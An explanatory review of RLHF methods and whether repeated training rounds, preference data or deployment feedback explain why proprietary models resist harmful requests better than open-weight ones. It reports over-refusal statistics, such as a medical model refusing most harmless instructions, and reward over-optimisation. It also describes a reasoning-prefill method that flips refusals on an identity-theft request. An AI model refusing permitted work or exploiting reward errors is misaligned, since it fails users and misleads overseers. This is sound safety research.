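# Multi-stage RLHF, human preference data and deployment feedback as explanations of the safety gap between proprietary and open language models

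## The claim, the models compared and how learning from preferences works

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, then train again to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on company servers and sell access to them. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others publish the weights, or trained parameters, of many of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. When researchers send harmful requests to both kinds of model, the ones kept on company servers usually comply less often.

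A common explanation points to training. Companies that sell access, so the argument goes, repeatedly run reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that steers a model towards answers people prefer. They own large collections of human judgments to run it with, and they see how millions of people use and misuse the finished product. These claims tend to travel together, but they are three hypotheses, and each could be true while the other two are false:

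- The rounds hypothesis: repeating RLHF, with fresh judgments on the current model's answers each time, makes a model safer than a single pass does.
- The data hypothesis: a larger stock of human preference judgments makes a model safer.
- The deployment hypothesis: logs, ratings and incidents from a released product let its maker repair failures that nobody found before release.

Multi-stage training, preference data and deployment feedback can vary independently. One developer might buy a million preference judgments and use them all in a single round of training. Another might run ten rounds on a small budget, or own a hugely popular chatbot and use little of its traffic for training. Each hypothesis also holds only if proprietary developers use more of the factor in question than open-weight developers do. This is hard to check because, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement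 Learning from Human Feedback*, the makers of the most complex models no longer publish full details of their training.

### An explanation that papers assert more often than they test

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) restaged the jury deliberations from Sidney Lumet's 1957 film with twelve copies of a language model. Each copy received one juror's personality and the same murder case. Ersoz ran the deliberations with OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o and with Meta's open-weight Llama-4-Scout, three times under each of three versions of the instructions. Seventeen of the 18 juries failed to reach a verdict. The Llama jurors changed their votes more often, on average 2.0 times per run under the standard instructions and 6.0 times when an added line told them to keep an open mind. GPT-4o's jurors averaged 1.0 in both conditions.

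Ersoz attributes this to RLHF, describing GPT-4o's as among the most intensive in the industry and Llama's as lighter, and concludes that the intensity of such training is the main factor in how flexible the jurors are. But the experiment doesn't vary RLHF. The two models come from different companies and have different architectures and training data. Ersoz acknowledges in the limitations section that OpenAI has not disclosed its RLHF procedure for GPT-4o and that architecture or data could account for the difference. Ersoz does argue against capability as the cause, because GPT-4o is the larger and generally higher-ranked model, so its jurors should have changed their votes more if capability made jurors flexible. This doesn't rule out that capability makes jurors stubborn. Changing a vote in a fictional trial is also not a measure of safety.

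Papers on safety itself draw the same inference, usually with more hedging. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, test 24 models on 904 scenarios and write that the better scores of closed models likely reflect "greater investment in alignment training and red-teaming" (red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures). They also state that they did not compare training regimes. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which presents a system for attacking AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), calls safety training "a key differentiator of proprietary systems". *DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2025) says that closed models conceal their alignment methods, then says in the next sentence that one of them, Claude 3 Opus, "likely" uses RLHF. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a different cause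 for a similar gap, the filters that companies place around their models. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations, so they are not enough to establish which is correct.

GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit neatly into either the proprietary or the open category, because OpenAI built it with a proprietary developer's expertise but published the weights, giving up control over access. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* reports that it does much worse than OpenAI's closed models and concludes that open-weight models lag. Petrova and Burden rank it seventh of 24 models and conclude that enough investment in alignment can close the gap.

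Some researchers are more careful. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) draws no firm conclusions about architecture from differences between model families, because the families' safety data, methods and effort are not directly comparable. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) treats the open-closed difference in its results as a descriptive pattern. The experimenters then ablated (disabled) the safety weights of one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and the success rate of their attack changed by 0.7 percentage points. Unlike a comparison of two finished products, this experiment tests the cause, though only in one model and under one type of attack.

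### Proprietary, open-weight and fully open

Proprietary and open models differ in how users can access them. Users reach a proprietary model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, typically over an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes open models as ones that users can download and run locally, with full control over how they deploy them.

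"Open" can mean open-weight or fully open. An open-weight model comes with its parameters and perhaps nothing else, while a fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. Many open-weight models are products of the same kind of private resources that the common explanation attributes only to closed models. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) notes that many of the open models it competes with benefit from proprietary datasets, heavy computation and undisclosed settings. Lambert cites Tülu 3, a recipe whose stages and data are public, as a fully open example of modern post-training. An outsider needs a release like that to count the preference judgments that went into a model and rerun the training with half of them. With an open-weight model, the outsider can study and alter the result but has to rely on the developer's account of how it was trained. With a proprietary model,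 the outsider doesn't have access to the weights either.

Researchers therefore test the two kinds of model in different ways. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) sent prompts to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models over the companies' APIs, and ran the open-weight models on their own machines. A local model's reply comes from its weights and whatever instructions the researchers supply, whereas a hosted service may also screen the question before the model receives it, add hidden instructions, or block the answer afterwards. A refusal looks much the same in both cases. Researchers also have less control over a hosted service. Nakao and Takemoto wanted every model to run without randomness or extended reasoning, but GPT-5's API did not accept a randomness setting and Google offered no way to switch off reasoning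 in its Gemini Pro models. A good score for a hosted service is therefore evidence about the service as a whole, and it leaves open how much of the result comes from the weights, and hence from RLHF.

### From text predictor to assistant

A model pretrained on general text continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, before any further training. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Pretraining does not teach the model to decline dangerous questions. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

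Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. The developer collects prompts and the answers it wants, written by people or by other models, and trains the model to reproduce those answers word by word. If the examples include refusals of harmful requests, the model also learns to refuse. SFT is limited because its examples are all answers to copy, with no bad answers marked as bad and no indication that one acceptable answer is better than another.

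Preference data fills that hole. The developer samples two answers to the same prompt and asks an annotator which is better. People find it hard to write down a rule for a good answer, and much easier to choose between two. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output layer changed so that it produces a single number, a score r, for any prompt and answer. To connect scores with choices, it assumes a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

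P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

The chance that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b depends only on how far a's score exceeds b's. Suppose someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email, and a refusal scores 2.4 while a set of instructions scores 1.4. The difference is 1, so the chance that the annotator prefers the refusal is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would also give 73%, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

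Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the annotators' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. It does this by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the whole dataset. In the email example, if an annotator chooses the refusal, the loss is 0.31 and the correction is small. If the annotator chooses the instructions, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as large, in the other direction. The formula cannot distinguish disagreement among annotators from indecision within each of them. The reward model learns the same one-point difference whether 27% of annotators firmly want the instructions or every annotator leans slightly towards refusal but wavers.

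With the reward model in place, reinforcement learning can begin. The language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The quantity it maximises is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from, usually the one that SFT produced. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the model in training gives, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. An answer that has become four times as probable as it was under the starting model contributes log 4, or about 1.4, which at β = 0.1 subtracts 0.14 points from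 the reward.

Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. With enough optimization against the reward model, the language model produces text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and neat mathematical reasoning that ends in badly wrong answers.

The size of β can have a large effect on safety. Lambert shows that the model that maximises the whole expression gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model refuses the email request once in 100 tries and otherwise complies, and refusing keeps its one-point advantage. The best model under the formula then refuses about 3% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.2 and more than 99% with β = 0.1, although the annotators' judgments are the same in all three cases. Real training only approaches this optimum,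 but the result complicates the data hypothesis because two developers with identical preference data can end up with models that behave very differently.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It solves the same reward-minus-penalty problem by widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the starting model. DPO is simpler and needs less computation, and many open-weight developers use it. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* adapts it to safety.

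One reason RLHF might produce safer behaviour than SFT alone is that it shows the model what to avoid. Another is that reinforcement learning may carry over better to situations absent from training. Lambert reports an experiment in which models learned to navigate city streets with compass directions and then had to use left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. A model would need that kind of transfer to keep refusing a harmful request after it is reworded. However, street navigation is very different from handling harmful requests, and the experiment compared training methods in general, without using human preferences.

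RLHF began in control problems, where success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that developers applied the same methods to language, where "better" has no such definition, and that they historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. Outsiders can test a finished proprietary model, but they can't see the reward model used to train it, which would show what the developer counted as a safe answer. RLHF is also now only one part of post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Leading developers repeat the whole process over many rounds.

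### Measuring safety

Most comparisons between models use a few proportions. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial attempts with which the model complies. An attempt may be a plain harmful request, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's training) or a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model reads during a task), so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which attack was used.

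A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message is useless, yet it has a perfect refusal rate and an attack success rate of zero. Evaluators can detect this failure by also testing harmless requests that are similar enough to the harmful ones that a model cannot tell them apart by surface features.

Nakao and Takemoto did this for models that control a robot attendant in a simulated hospital room. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, to generate 270 harmful instructions, such as "The emergency alarm panel is sounding. Ignore it." They then had another model rewrite each one as a harmless instruction of similar length and structure, without using simple negation. Their main measure, the violation rate, is similar to attack success rate. It is the share of responses to harmful instructions in which a judge model, GPT-5.4, found a breach of the American Medical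 Association's ethical principles. They counted only outright refusals of harmless instructions as over-refusal, not needless warnings.

Adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models lowered their average violation rate by only 5.5 percentage points, and all 17 still had rates above 70%. One of them, the medical model medgemma-4b-it, also went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%, a change that testing with harmful prompts alone would have missed.

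Across all 72 models in the study, violation rates and over-refusal rates were almost unrelated, so low violation rates do not generally come from refusing everything. Among the seven Claude models, however, those with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions, with a rank correlation of −0.89, and the seven Gemini models showed nearly the same pattern. A developer can apparently lower one rate while raising the other by making a model more or less cautious. A table of attack success rates would make the more cautious model look better because it leaves out the added refusals of harmless instructions.

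A model's average harm score on harmful requests depends on both how often it refuses and how harmful its answers are when it does not. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, reports harm scores for all responses and for only those where the model did not refuse. Closed models had the lower overall score mainly because they refused more often. When they did answer, their answers were about as harmful as those of open models. The over-refusal rate is also incomplete without the harm score. InternAgent, a model specialised for science, had an over-refusal rate of zero on the same benchmark but the second-highest harm score of the 31 models.

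## Training in stages and repeated rounds

A training pipeline can have many stages, such as SFT and reinforcement learning, and still collect human judgments in only one round. The best-documented example of a pipeline with many stages and many rounds is Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023. The models are long out of date, but Meta described the training in detail and published the weights.

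### Llama 2-Chat, stage by stage

Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta got better results from 27,540 examples written for the project than from millions of examples in third-party datasets.

For the safety examples, annotators picked a type of risk, such as criminal activity or unqualified medical advice, and a type of attack, such as role play or a false premise. They wrote a prompt that combined the two, then wrote the answer the model should give. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples. By then, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta asked annotators to compare answers instead of writing them.

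The comparisons, more than a million in all, trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Bomb-making instructions can be helpful and unsafe at once, and a single score would have to blur the two. Annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and Meta built this into the loss:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula and m is a margin, which is larger when the annotator saw a clear difference. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.69 with m = 1 and 0.31 without a margin, so the margin makes training keep pushing the two scores apart.

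The safety reward model matched annotators' preferences on 94.3% of safety comparisons where they had rated one answer significantly better, but on only 55.3% of those where they saw a negligible difference. The helpfulness model was nearly as accurate on the clear safety comparisons, at 89.9%, but the safety model was much less accurate than the helpfulness model on clear helpfulness comparisons, at 64.6% against 80.7%.

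Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so Meta combined the two scores with a switch:

- If the prompt carries a safety tag, or the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, so the method depends heavily on the prompt tags. On an untagged prompt, once an answer's safety score clears 0.15, a higher score does not increase its reward.

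Meta used the scores in two ways. The first was rejection sampling, in which the current model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. Meta sampled answers only from its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters (70B), and trained the smaller models on the answers selected from it. The second was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model generates one answer per prompt, and the algorithm updates the model after every batch. For the 70B model, a PPO run took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours.

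Another stage, context distillation, trains a model to act as if an instruction were always in its prompt. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of adversarial prompts, collected the answers, and trained the model to give the same answers without the sentence. This made some good answers vague, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

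More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, red-teamed successive versions of Meta's model, and Meta used their findings in the next round of training.

### What changed from version to version

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling, and after that it followed rejection sampling with PPO.

Meta's most informative safety measurement is the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer during red teaming. For the 7B model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several exercises, so the average time an attacker needed for each success rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. Early versions would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it anyway, or comply if the request came as a song or a story. On average, each new candidate also resisted 90% of the prompts that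 had worked in earlier exercises. This is weaker evidence than the hourly rate because Meta trained on data from those exercises, whereas the hourly rate came from testers who were free to look for new weaknesses.

Meta also used its own reward models to compare each version with ChatGPT, and Llama 2-Chat was ahead on both safety and helpfulness after V3. Because Llama 2-Chat had been trained against those reward models, Meta repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as judge. The lead shrank, but the last version still won more than 60% of the time. On about 2,000 adversarial prompts, human raters found that Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to ChatGPT's or lower, although Touvron and colleagues caution that the content standards probably favour Meta's models. Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of harmless prompts that looked dangerous,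 such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

An open-weight developer was running a multi-round RLHF pipeline in 2023, and in its own tests, its model roughly matched a proprietary competitor on safety. This counts against the idea that only closed developers use repeated RLHF.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from repetition, because Meta also collected more data, retrained its reward models, added red-team prompts and changed the algorithm between versions. It did not compare five rounds with one round that used the same number of judgments. Repetition also made the model worse at writing rhyming poems in V3, which Meta had trained only on answers from V2. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions.

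### Why each round needs new judgments

A reward model is trained on answers from a particular version of the language model. As further training changes the language model, its answers become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Touvron and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for collecting new comparisons on the latest model before each tuning round. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Anthropic's researchers were the first to use this iterated approach, in 2022, because their reward model had been trained on too few high-scoring answers to rank them well.

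Researchers call the resulting failure, in which scores rise while answers get worse, reward over-optimisation. It is hard to measure with real annotators, who would have to judge thousands of answers at every step. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a language model against those smaller models. The language model's gold score rose at first and later fell.

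For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows

R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Take a = 1 and b = 0.5 as an illustration. The gold score peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7, and by the time d reaches 7.4 the whole gain has gone.

Gao and colleagues then calculated from the formula that covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add b·d·log k to the final score. In the illustration, a single round covering a distance of 7.4 ends with a gold score of zero, while four rounds that together cover that distance end at 5.1, with each round stopping before its own peak.

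This idealised result assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. New rounds also do not remove every kind of error. When a reward model's mistakes are random, picking the highest-scoring answers partly means picking the luckiest ones. The formula includes this loss in a, which repeated rounds do not change. In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not replace fresh judgments, though the result may depend on the training settings.

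Wolf and colleagues trained a small language model of 410 million parameters over four rounds, again using a gold reward model instead of people to provide the preferences. Each round used preferences on 1,000 instructions. The gap between the trained reward model and the gold one narrowed from round to round, and most of the improvement came in the first three, but some over-optimisation remained at the end.

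Their comparison of ways to reuse data helps separate the rounds hypothesis from the data hypothesis. In one version, each reward model learned only from the newest batch, so the fourth had no more data than the first. Four rounds still gave much better results than one. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round model's gold scores became negative, while the fourth-round model's stayed positive. Judgments on the current model's answers therefore help even when each reward model trains on the same amount of data. Pooling all the batches worked even better, so the amount of data also mattered.

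More rounds did not always help, so the number of rounds a developer runs is not a reliable measure of improvement. The reliable method was to restart the language model from its SFT version each round and keep only the accumulated judgments. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's model, it over-optimised in the second round and never recovered.

A more recent result puts a limit on what one batch of judgments can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove in a simplified model of the problem that the gain in true quality is at most

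σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in quality among possible answers and p the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data term's limit by only about 21%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

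The proof assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality, as in a single batch. In a second round, the answers come from a model that has already learned from the first round's judgments, so the assumption fails and the ceiling may not apply. This is a theoretical reason to think that collecting judgments over several rounds can achieve more than collecting them all at once.

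None of these three studies measured safety. Their gold models score the general quality of answers and don't treat harmful requests separately. The Llama 2-Chat study measured safety but made no controlled comparison. Together, these studies make the rounds hypothesis plausible, but none of them trained the same model with one round and with five and then attacked both versions.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

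Meta handles the conflict between helpfulness and safety by switching between two scores. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead treats safety as a constraint. Annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

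The language model then learns to maximise the average reward while the average cost stays below a limit. In practice it maximises

E[R] − λ(E[C] + s)

where s sets how strict the limit is and λ is the price of harm. The training algorithm raises λ when the average cost is too high and lowers it when the model is within the limit. With a fixed price, the developer has to guess the right balance in advance. The researchers tried seven fixed prices between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as the adjustable one. However, the limit applies to the average, so a model can satisfy it and still give some very harmful answers.

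"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an open model with little resistance to harmful requests, with red-team prompts added from the second round on. On the paper's own test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human judgments, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

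The drop in harmful answers shows the effect of a full safety pipeline on a model that barely had one. How much the second and third rounds added is unclear, because they also introduced new prompts. Annotators were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreeing with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

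Dai and colleagues released the data and code for all three rounds, so an outsider could repeat the experiment with fewer of them.

### Written rules in place of human judgments

Other methods replace human judgments with a model's. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, describes how to train a harmless assistant "without any human feedback labels for harms". People write a short list of principles, and a model applies them to produce the training data. One aim was for the assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of being evasive, and the paper reports a "relatively harmless" assistant that does not evade questions. Another aim was to change the assistant's behaviour faster, since developers can edit the principles without collecting new labels. Training for helpfulness still used human feedback, so the method only partly replaced RLHF.

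Principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave a lot to the model's discretion. OpenAI's researchers wanted tighter control. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break a policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is then

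R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of them, and each w is a weight. There are about 20 such terms for each type of response. To set the weights, the researchers generated good and bad answers automatically and adjusted the weights until the better answer in each pair led by at least one point. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the instructions for the grading model.

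They compared this with ordinary RLHF on human safety judgments. Members of the research team, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated the results:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety judgments | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

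The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, is highest for the model trained with rule-based rewards. It is also higher for the model with no safety data than for the one trained on human safety judgments, because it gives unsafe answers and needless refusals equal weight. A developer who worries more about harm could reasonably rank the models differently. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 4% of answers were unsafe with rule-based rewards, 0.2% with human judgments, and 31% with helpfulness data alone.

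The human preference data also caused a problem at first. After the first training run, the model refused every harmless request in the test set. The comparisons for harmless prompts had included too few refusals with low ratings, so the reward model had not learned that refusing was wrong there. Mu and colleagues had to repair the data before they could make the comparison. The annotators had months of experience with similar work and were instructed to collect varied answers, so the problem was more the balance of the data than anyone's judgment.

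In both of these methods, the written rules produce labels or scores, and the model in training never sees the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text itself. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it prompts together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and collect its reasoning and answers. A second model with access to the policy filters out the poor ones.
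3. Remove the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Run reinforcement learning, with the second model scoring the answers against the policy.

People write the policy but don't have to label answers or write examples of reasoning. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in a simple cipher for an untraceable payment method and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, works out that the policy forbids it, and refuses.

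OpenAI compared o1, the first model family it trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reports that o1 was better both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests, whereas most safety training improves one at the expense of the other. But o1 also differs from GPT-4o in that it reasons before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning the policy from the effect of reasoning.

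OpenAI, whose models' safety is commonly attributed to superior human feedback, developed both rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment. These methods rely little or not at all on human safety judgments. If OpenAI's products rely mainly on methods like these, a large stock of human preference data would be a poor explanation for how they respond to harmful requests, even if it makes them more helpful.

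### Safety before post-training

Another approach starts earlier, with the pretraining data. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its creators scored web documents for risk, rephrased moderately unsafe ones with more context, and turned highly unsafe ones into educational articles or conversations in which an assistant refuses.

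The researchers gave the same safety post-training to SafeLM and to SmolLM2, its counterpart with ordinary pretraining. Both models then resisted harmful requests well. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, SmolLM2 complied with them much more often, while SafeLM changed little. However, SafeLM was markedly worse at general tasks.

The researchers then tried to give an ordinary model SafeLM's more durable safety without its weaker general ability. The ordinary model wrote answers to safety prompts and learned to match the probabilities SafeLM gave for each next word. Later fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on this student model by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model that had only had safety post-training. The student averaged 48.2% on tests of general ability, against 27.4% for SafeLM. These are small models, but the result adds pretraining data as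 a variable that the three hypotheses leave out. Two developers could run identical RLHF and get models with more or less durable safety because they pretrained on different data.

### What developers have documented

OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations, then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning. Anthropic trained its models of the same year in repeated rounds, each starting again from the SFT model.

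For reasoning models the picture is more varied. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, summarise how several open-weight models acquired their safety behaviour:

- DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, went through a late reinforcement learning stage with a dedicated safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with labels of safe or unsafe.
- Two smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 learned from about 800,000 of its outputs. They had no reinforcement learning, and no safety training of their own is on record.
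- Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model completed four stages of post-training, including two kinds of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B skipped the reinforcement learning and learned from the larger model's outputs and predictions.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went through deliberative alignment, with an SFT stage and then reinforcement learning.

"Open-weight" therefore covers both models with a dedicated safety stage and models with no documented safety training. One model family can include both kinds, and a benchmark that tests the distilled R1 models because they fit on a single machine does not test the pipeline that produced R1.

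The distilled models still refuse some requests, which they presumably learned from R1's answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that these refusals can depend on the first sentence of the model's reasoning. They asked the distilled Llama model how to commit identity theft and supplied different opening sentences for its reasoning. The model refused in all 15 attempts when the reasoning began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", but almost always complied when it began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". The other distilled model behaved similarly. In gpt-oss-20b, which has learned to consult a policy, the decision formed more gradually over the course of the reasoning. The researchers studied prompts where each model's outcome was uncertain to begin with, so the finding concerns borderline cases.

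Most of the public information about how proprietary models are trained describes methods. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) states that the o1 family "is trained with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning", and the company's account of deliberative alignment outlines the safety training. The paper on rule-based rewards gives more detail and includes code, but it tests a simplified policy on experimental models. It reports the amount of human safety data as a share of the comparisons, about 1%, and describes the largest model as similar in size to GPT-4.

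To test the rounds hypothesis, an outsider would need to know how many rounds a released model went through, how many judgments each round used, how many of those came from people, and how safe the model was after each round. Meta published much of this for Llama 2-Chat. As long as proprietary developers withhold such details, outsiders cannot confirm that proprietary models go through more rounds than open-weight ones.

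## How human preference data is collected and what more of it buys

Each new round of RLHF needs new human judgments, and according to the data hypothesis, a developer with more of them gets a safer model. How plausible this is depends on how much a model learns from each judgment, which varies with the prompt, the two answers being compared and the annotators' instructions.

### Collecting comparisons

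At Meta, an annotator working on Llama 2-Chat first wrote a prompt, often as the next turn in a longer conversation. To make the answers differ, two variants of the model responded at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. The annotator picked the better answer and graded it as significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better. Touvron and colleagues chose this simple format mainly because it let them collect more varied prompts.

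Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches and held back 1,000 from each for testing. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last because more annotators joined and the existing ones got faster. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones.

The later comparisons were also harder to judge. As the model improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share they graded "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. Annotators agree with each other less on such pairs. The last three batches contain 45% of Meta's comparisons, so the total overstates how many clear preferences the data contains. However, those batches kept the reward models up to date.

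Datasets of the same size can also differ in quality. When Meta bought written example answers for supervised fine-tuning, it found that the choice of annotation vendor could markedly change the resulting model's performance.

### How safety judgments differ

For safety comparisons, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke a harmful reply, then chose the safer of two replies according to written guidelines. They also recorded whether each reply was safe. In 18% of Meta's safety comparisons, the preferred reply was safe and the other unsafe. Both replies were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. Meta excluded any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one.

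Fewer than one in five safety comparisons contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. Meta's safety reward model picked the preferred answer in 94.3% of those pairs. Its accuracy was only 56.9% when both answers were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Meta improved its reward model without collecting more comparisons by adding a term to the training loss that used the safety labels. The share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

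Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SAFERLHF*, describe an open dataset with more detailed labels. They built it in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote example prompts for 19 categories of harm, including insults, copyright, cybercrime and human trafficking. Language models then generated 77.6% of the 44,600 prompts, in sets of three with increasing severity, and added background to some of them, such as a reason for wanting to poison one's boss.
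2. Three small models based on Meta's Llama family answered the prompts. After each first answer, the model wrote ten more. The researchers took the three least similar to the first, discarded garbled text and picked one of the rest at random for the comparison.
3. Annotators labelled each pair of prompt and answer as safe or unsafe, then gave unsafe pairs one or more harm categories and a severity level. A person can deal with minor harm alone. Moderate harm needs government or professional intervention, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources.
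4. As in Safe RLHF, annotators ranked the two answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also gave a single overall preference, so that researchers could compare the two approaches.

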